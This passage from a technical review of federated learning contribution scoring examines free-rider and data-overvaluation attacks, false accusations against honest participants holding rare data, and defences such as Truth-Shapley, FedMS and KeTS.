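This is a serious failure if the scores are used to pay participants. It is much less serious for detecting poisoned updates, because ACE does not show that an update can raise the validation loss and still earn a good marginal-loss score, but it shows that a good score is no evidence of good data or good faith.

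Chen and Li (2026) describe a similar problem in a summary of their conference paper. In some cases, disguised updates that contributed nothing real received about 15% to 20% of the total score, often without reducing the model's performance in the short term. The summary doesn't give the number of participants, but with five or six, 15% to 20% would be roughly an equal share.

### Why detectors looked the wrong way

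Xu and colleagues ran five existing detectors against ACE on CIFAR-10, under CFFL and RFFL. Four (Multi-Krum, a version of the trimmed mean, FABA and Sniper) flag updates far from the rest, and FoolsGold flags participants whose updates are suspiciously alike. None of the five flagged the attacker in more than two of the 60 rounds, whereas picking one participant at random each round would have found it in about six.

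Detection worse than chance suggests that the attacker's updates were consistently more ordinary than those of honest participants, whose updates vary because their data differ. If the server reversed the test and suspected whoever is closest to the centre, it would also accuse honest participants with typical data, and an attacker could avoid detection by adding some noise.

Less careful free-riders are easier to find. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) simulated five participants, including one free-rider who copied a very small amount of data until it matched the average data size and made no attempt to imitate the group. A simple threshold on the paper's contribution score was effective at finding the free-rider.

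Another approach is to examine the participant's data indirectly. *FRIDA* (2024) uses privacy attacks as a detector. The server tries to infer from an update what data its sender trained on, and looks for signs that the sender used none. The paper reports better results than earlier detectors, especially with uneven data. Gauntlet compares assigned and random text for the same purpose. However, FRIDA's method needs access to updates that reveal something about private data, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

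Any such detector must also avoid flagging unusual honest participants. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) tests this by including both a free-rider and an honest participant who holds rare but informative classes.

### When past scores buy influence

The difference between a good update and a good participant matters most when a server carries scores into later rounds. GDR and RFFL keep a running average of each participant's scores and use it as the participant's weight in the aggregate.

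In the RFFL row of the table, ACE raised the attacker's share from 4.5% to 19.6%. Suppose the attacker's weight rises to match, and it then switches from helping to sending a harmful update. If the one-number model starts at 1, nine honest participants send −1 and the attacker sends +1, the loss ends at 0.008 with an attacker weight of 4.5% and at 0.154, about 19 times as much, with a weight of 19.6%. A leave-one-out score would reflect the harm in that round, but the server would already have given the attacker the extra weight. Xu and colleagues did not test such a switch, since their attacker wants the model to succeed.

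*Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) raises a concern about participants who behave well at first and start free-riding later. Contribution scores often depend on past rounds, so they can be slow to reflect the change. A running score that quickly discounts older rounds, like FedSV's, limits the problem.

### Overstating the value of data

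ACE's attacker could change only the models that counted in its favour. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a system in which a participant can also spoil the models that count against it.

In this system, the server assigns a value to each block of a participant's data, such as a rental company's records from one region. After the main model is finished, the server asks participants to train more models on different combinations of blocks and compares the results. The server can't see the data, so it can't check whether participants used the blocks they were asked to use.

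Suppose a participant holds blocks A and B, the main model is 90% accurate, and a model trained honestly without A is 89% accurate. Leave-one-out then values A at one point. But the participant still supplies B when the model without A is trained. If it corrupts B for that comparison and accuracy falls to 60%, A appears to be worth 30 points. It can inflate B's score the same way, by corrupting A when B is left out. The main model stays at 90% because the participant trained it honestly.

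Zheng and colleagues tested the attack in 90 runs with three participants and 11 or 12 data blocks in total. The attacker's Shapley value rose by an average of 106% to 210%, depending on the kind of federated learning, and the other participants' total fell by the same amount. Leave-one-out values rose by as much as 53,000%, mainly because the honest values were close to zero. The distorted values also led the server to choose worse data. When it trained on the two rental-data blocks with the highest Shapley values, accuracy was 83.5% with the attack and 89.9% without it.

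This attack works only if the server retrains models to compute scores. Most of the federated scores described earlier recombine stored updates, so each participant has already sent its update and can't send a different one for each comparison.

For servers that do retrain, Zheng and colleagues propose Truth-Shapley. It calculates a participant's total value only from models trained on all of its data blocks or none of them. The participant takes no part in training the models that exclude its data, and better performance by the others can only raise its value, so it has no reason to make any of them worse. It could still shift value from one of its blocks to another without changing its total. In the experiments, the attack did not change Truth-Shapley values.

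The guarantee assumes that each participant believes the best it can offer the model is all of its real data. The method is also slow, because the number of models grows exponentially with the number of participants and the number of blocks per participant. With four blocks each, three participants require about 128 models and twenty participants require about 17 million.

### Paying for honest data

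Truth-Shapley makes participants use the data they have declared, but they could have altered those data before training. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses that earlier step. Participants submit data sets to a trusted mediator, who scores them on validation data that no participant has seen. The score is the log probability that the resulting model assigns to the validation data.

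The logarithm matters because it penalises false confidence. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected log score of −0.61, and exaggerating to 90% lowers it to −0.76. Accuracy would treat the two forecasts alike, since both predict rain. Sim and colleagues make the same point about training data, where a participant might add backdoor triggers without changing the most likely class, and validation accuracy would not penalise it.

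Researchers have proved that submitting true data maximises a participant's expected Shapley value under certain assumptions. All participants must agree on a Bayesian model, which represents its own uncertainty as probabilities, and the validation data must follow that model. Each participant must also believe that the others are truthful, and nobody may submit data under several names. In tests with three participants, honest data scored higher than halved, duplicated, mislabelled or noisy data. This advantage could disappear when the researchers added enough noise to the validation answers, because deliberately degraded data then produced a model whose lower confidence suited the noisy answers.

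Hiding the validation data alone would not stop ACE, because its attacker does not need to see them. In Sim and colleagues' work, participants submit data once, while in federated learning every participant receives a new model to study in each round. Sim and colleagues treat federated learning as a different setting and leave non-Bayesian models to future work.

Incentives of this kind also work only on participants who want the reward, so a saboteur who cares only about damaging the model could accept a lower payment. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes participants who want both to poison the model and to inflate the value of their data.

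## Honest participants who receive low scores

A saboteur may knowingly accept a low score, but honest participants can get one too, for example if they hold rare data.

### A hospital with rare cases

Suppose ten hospitals train a diagnostic model together, and one of them treats most of the region's cases of a rare disease. The server validates the model on data from 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have the disease. That hospital's update helps the model recognize the disease but makes it slightly less confident in its predictions for other patients.

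| Validation patients | Loss with the clinic | Loss without it | Clinic's leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 with common conditions | 0.300 | 0.290 | −0.010 |
| 20 with the rare disease | 0.900 | 1.300 | +0.400 |
| All 1,000 | 0.312 | 0.310 | −0.002 |

Removing the clinic improves the average loss but makes the model much worse for the clinic's own patients. In the earlier one-number example, validation data from all four participants were enough to make the unusual participant's score positive. Here, even a perfectly representative validation set gives the clinic a negative score if 2% of all patients have the disease. The score becomes positive only above about 2.4%.

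Scores from a small validation set also depend partly on chance. Suppose 4% of all patients have the disease and the losses in each group stay the same, so the clinic's true score is +0.006. A random set of 100 patients would still include two or fewer with the disease about 23% of the time, and the clinic would then score below zero.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Is Shapley Value fair?*, studied participants of this kind, which they call Mavericks. They simulated 50 honest participants, five of whom trained in each round. When one participant owned all the images of one class, its Shapley value was below average early in training and then rose towards the average, although it held far more data than the others. When there were two or three Mavericks, their scores were close to average from the start.

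These scores affect the model if the server uses them to choose participants. In one test, the researchers' own method, which favours unusual data early on, almost immediately reached an accuracy that selection by Shapley value took about 100 rounds to reach. The low scores had some justification, because including a Maverick in every round reduced accuracy in the long run.

The experiments are more convincing than the proof. Huang and colleagues define a participant's influence as the loss with the participant minus the loss without it, so a low value means the participant is useful. But they then treat a low value as a sign that the score undervalues the participant.

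Pejo also ran tests in which all participants were honest. When 20 of them had uneven data, leave-one-out scores on census records and film reviews moved clearly away from zero in both directions, while Shapley scores stayed within a narrower range.

### The same data under another aggregation rule

Pejo and colleagues examined how much a score depends on the server's aggregation rule, in a study also known as *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning*. Five participants trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and the researchers repeated each test ten times. They compared the plain average with four alternatives:

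- FedProx, which discourages participants from moving far from the shared model while they train
- FedNova, which adjusts updates for how much training each participant did
- Krum, which keeps one update
- Zeno, which keeps the updates with the best add-one scores

The researchers computed two scores for each of the five participants: an approximate Shapley value based on loss, and a similarity score based on the angle between the participant's update and the aggregate. They rescaled each set of scores to be positive and add up to 1, so an equal share is 0.2 and the results do not show who originally scored below zero.

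In one test, the participants had similar images, but the researchers replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones. The table shows average scores under some of the rules.

| Labels redrawn at random | Similarity, plain average | Similarity, Krum | Shapley, plain average | Shapley, FedProx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.215 | 0.188 | 0.203 | 0.182 |
| 25% | 0.213 | 0.190 | 0.193 | 0.200 |
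| 50% | 0.206 | 0.192 | 0.197 | 0.191 |
| 75% | 0.193 | 0.219 | 0.218 | 0.226 |
| 100% | 0.173 | 0.212 | 0.189 | 0.201 |

The similarity score ranked the participants in the right order under the plain average, but under Krum the participant with only correct labels fell from first place to last. Pejo and colleagues suspect that Krum had difficulty choosing an update when nearly every participant had bad labels. The similarity score probably made this worse. Krum's aggregate is a single participant's update, so if that participant has bad labels, participants with similar updates score well and the one with clean labels does not.

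The Shapley scores were unreliable even when the rule stayed the same. Under the plain average, the participant with 75% random labels had the highest score. Statistical tests mostly found no significant difference between scores under the plain average and under the other rules, but the scores were imprecise. Their standard deviation between runs of the experiment was about 0.03 to 0.06 under the plain average and FedProx, so a single run could have put the five participants in almost any order.

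When participants held very different amounts of data, the one with 51% of the images had the lowest average Shapley score under the plain average (0.187) and the highest under FedProx (0.215). This reversal could also be due to chance. The similarity scores in this test differed significantly between rules, but by no more than about 0.001. The paper reports a root-mean-square difference of 0.17 between these similarity scores, which contradicts the printed averages.

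The researchers tuned the participants' learning rate and other training settings separately for each aggregation rule, so some of the change in scores may come from these settings rather than from the rule. A real server would probably also tune them separately.

The similarity score always ranked the attacker last in tests with one attacker and four honest participants, but a threshold taken from those tests could flag honest participants elsewhere. Under the plain average, an attacker who reversed its update scored 0.145 and honest participants scored about 0.214, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. In the test with uneven amounts of data, the same threshold would have flagged the honest participants with 14%, 10% and 6% of the images, who scored 0.128, 0.091 and 0.054.

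### When the rule discards an update before scoring

The Shapley score did not separate an attacker who trained on flipped labels from the honest participants. The attacker's mean score was 0.192 under plain averaging, slightly above that of one honest participant, and was the highest of the five participants' scores under Zeno. Pejo and colleagues explain that a robust rule can suppress the harm before scoring, as FedTruth did with the tenfold attacker.

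Such a rule can also suppress useful updates. Suppose one of the model's parameters matters only for the rare disease. The specialist clinic sends +5 for it and the other nine hospitals send 0. The plain average moves the parameter by 0.5, but the median leaves it unchanged whether or not the clinic takes part. The clinic therefore gets no credit for this part of its update, even if every validation patient has the disease.

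Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, compared eight aggregation rules in more than 20,000 training runs without attackers. They divided CIFAR-10 or the 100-class CIFAR-100 among three participants, and MNIST or Fashion-MNIST among five. They varied how much data each participant had but kept the mix of classes similar, so they could use a participant's share of the data to estimate its true contribution.

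The table shows CIFAR-10 results when participants passed through their data twice per round. Each figure is the average error for the worst-scored participant in a run, in percentage points of the total score.

| Amounts of data | Plain average | Krum |
|---|---|---|
| Very uneven | 12.6 | 35.8 |
| Slightly uneven | 6.1 | 19.3 |
| Nearly equal | 6.0 | 10.2 |

When participants had nearly equal amounts of data, giving everyone the same score would on average have been more accurate than using Shapley values under any of the eight rules, on all four data sets. Score differences between participants who contribute about the same are therefore poor grounds for accusing anyone.

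Scores also changed a lot from one rule to another. In some runs with three participants, one participant's share of the total changed by as much as 50 percentage points. The difference reached 30 points even between the plain average and other rules. Geimer and colleagues found a similar spread of differences under all three splits, so making the amounts of data more equal did not solve the problem. They report shares instead of rankings, and a large change in a share need not change anyone's rank. But if a server uses a fixed threshold, such a change can turn an accepted participant into a suspect.

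### Lowering someone else's score

A participant can also deliberately lower an honest participant's score. Suppose a model has one parameter, currently 0, and the loss is the square of its distance from 1. Only one of four participants has data that show where the parameter should go, and it sends an update of +4. The others send 0, so the average moves the parameter to 1 and the loss falls to 0. Without the informed participant, the loss would stay at 1, so that participant's leave-one-out score is +1.

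If one of the others is an attacker and also sends +4, the average moves the parameter to 2 and the loss is 1. Without the informed participant, the average of the remaining three updates would be 1.33 and the loss 0.11. The informed participant now scores −0.89 for the same update, and so does the attacker.

Pejo and colleagues tested an attack of this kind with five participants under the plain average. The attacker saw everyone else's updates before sending its own and had 1% to 3% of the validation data. The table shows the average change in the target's score when the attack ran over several rounds, as a percentage of its score without an attack.

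| Data | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Census records, similar participants | 5% | 2% |
| Census records, uneven | 263% | 1% |
| Clothing images, similar participants | 174% | 965% |
| Clothing images, uneven | 63% | 36% |

A fall of more than 100% turns a positive score negative. The percentages vary greatly between runs, partly because some original scores were close to zero. The change in the first leave-one-out figure was not statistically significant.

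Pejo and colleagues say that a target with unusual data is easier to isolate, because the attacker can undermine its contribution without affecting everyone else's. The specialist clinic would be such a target. But in every case the attacker's own score fell by more than the target's, and repeating the attack raised the model's loss so much that ordinary monitoring would reveal the attack.

A participant that raises its own score can also lower the scores of others. In a second attack, on census records, the attacker had the full validation set and designed its update to maximise its own score. Over several rounds, its Shapley value rose by 236% with similar participants and 39% with uneven data. Its leave-one-out score rose by 2,120% and 3,862% respectively, but these were increases of only 0.004 and 0.008. With similar participants, the others' Shapley values often fell as the attacker's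 rose, although the others had changed nothing.

### How many accusations would be right

When attackers are rare, a test can flag more honest participants than attackers, just as a spam filter can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 participants are attackers, and a test flags 90% of attackers and 10% of honest participants. On average, it flags 4.5 attackers and 9.5 honest participants, so only about a third of the flagged participants are attackers.

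With 20 attackers, the same test would flag 18 attackers and 8 honest participants, so about 69% of the flags would be right. Many experiments use roughly this proportion of attackers or a higher one, which makes a flag look more reliable than it would be in a system with few attackers. With no attackers, the test would flag ten honest participants.

With five attackers, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 4.7% for half the flags to be correct. False alarms may also be unevenly distributed, which the overall rate does not show. If the 9.5 honest participants flagged are mostly small hospitals and specialist clinics, the test repeatedly excludes data from the same kinds of patients.

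### Averaging over rounds and runs

If false alarms occur independently in each round, repeated testing removes most of them. An honest participant with a 10% chance of being flagged in each round would receive at least five flags in ten rounds only 0.2% of the time, while an attacker with a 90% chance would almost always receive that many. Repeated testing doesn't help the specialist clinic, because its low score isn't due to chance.

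*FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) also averages over aggregation rules. The server picks one of five rules at random in each round and repeats the entire training process to get many estimates of each participant's Shapley value. In each of 324 scenarios, the researchers compared 30 such runs with one run under each of eight fixed rules. The scores varied less with FedRandom in 94% of scenarios, and the average standard deviation was at least four times smaller.

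The comparison favours FedRandom because Krum, the clear outlier in the 2024 study, is among the eight fixed rules but not among FedRandom's five. FedRandom also improved the consistency of scores much more than their accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with nearly equal amounts of data and two passes per round, the standard deviation fell from 0.057 to 0.005, but the distance from the participants' data shares fell only from 0.349 to 0.342. According to the abstract, this distance fell by more than a third in half of all scenarios, but in the paper's averages only three of 36 settings improved that much, and the median improvement was about 11%.

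FedRandom also requires a lot of computation, since the server must do the 30 runs in addition to the main training if it uses a different rule for the final model. Geimer and colleagues argue that this much computation may be acceptable for a few organisations with powerful hardware.

### Lower weights instead of exclusion

A server can reduce a suspected participant's weight without deciding whether the participant is an attacker. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* recommends lower weights for both noisy and adversarial updates.

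In the illustration with five attackers, excluding everyone flagged would reduce the attackers' share of the average from 5% to 0.6%, but would also remove 9.5 honest participants. Halving the weight of everyone flagged would preserve half of those honest participants' influence, but would reduce the attackers' share only to about 3%. Lowering weights is therefore a reasonable response to slightly harmful updates, but a poor one to an attacker who can do serious damage with a small share.

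Selection by score can also exclude honest participants gradually. In the Maverick experiments, selection by Shapley value did not choose the participant with rare data often enough early in training, when the model most needed those data, though it never formally banned anyone.

### Validation scores for each group

The clinic's value is obvious once the server reports losses separately for patients with common and rare conditions. Yang, Jarin and colleagues (2024), in *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning*, build a score from this idea. Their method, FedMS, computes a separate Shapley value for each class and gives more weight to classes the model finds difficult. If the current accuracy on class $c$ is $a_c$, its weight is

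$$\beta_c = \frac{\exp\big((1-a_c)/T\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((1-a_k)/T\big)},$$

where $T$ controls how strongly the weights favour difficult classes. With two classes at 90% and 20% accuracy and $T = 1$, the weights are 33% and 67%, however few patients belong to the second class. As the model improves on that class, its weight falls.

The researchers tested FedMS on MNIST with 50 participants, five of whom trained in each round. Two of the 50, the Mavericks, each owned all the images of one digit. Accuracy was similar with and without the Mavericks under plain averaging with random selection, S-FedAvg, which selects by ordinary Shapley value, and the method that Huang and colleagues had proposed. With FedMS, accuracy was higher when the Mavericks took part, so the server was using their data.

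The Mavericks also received higher scores under FedMS than under the other methods. The accuracy result is stronger and more direct evidence that they deserved higher scores, because the FedMS score gives extra weight to the classes only they hold.

Scoring each group separately requires enough validation examples in every group. With 20 rare-disease patients, one changed diagnosis moves the group's accuracy by five percentage points. The server's operator also has to know which groups matter, and may not know about a condition that only one hospital treats. Yang and colleagues warn that attackers could pose as Mavericks to exploit the extra weight Mavericks receive, and leave this problem to future work.

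### A second kind of test

A server can exclude only the suspects who also fail a second test. If that test has the same error rates as the first one in the illustration, and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 4 attackers and 1 honest participant fail both. The share of accusations that are correct rises from 32% to about 81%, while the share of attackers caught falls from 90% to 81%.

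That improvement depends on the second test measuring something different. A test of how far an update is from the others would probably flag the specialist clinic again. In *KeTS*, Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) instead compare each participant's updates with its own earlier ones. They expect an honest participant's updates to point in a consistent direction because its data stay the same, while an attacker who recalculates the update every round changes direction more erratically.

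KeTS measures the angle and distance between a participant's consecutive updates. Larger changes reduce the participant's trust score, and the server groups participants by score. In tests with six untargeted attacks, KeTS beat the best competing defence by an average of more than 24% on MNIST and 14% on Fashion-MNIST. These figures measure the model's performance, so they are only indirect evidence of how many honest participants KeTS spared.

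The method could also wrongly flag honest participants, because it immediately sets a participant's trust score to zero if an update points more than 90 degrees away from their previous one. An honest participant might send such an update late in training, when useful updates are small and random variation can determine their direction. An attacker who trains on the same false labels in every round could also look perfectly consistent. Consistency is therefore more useful as a second check on a participant with a low validation score than as proof of honesty.
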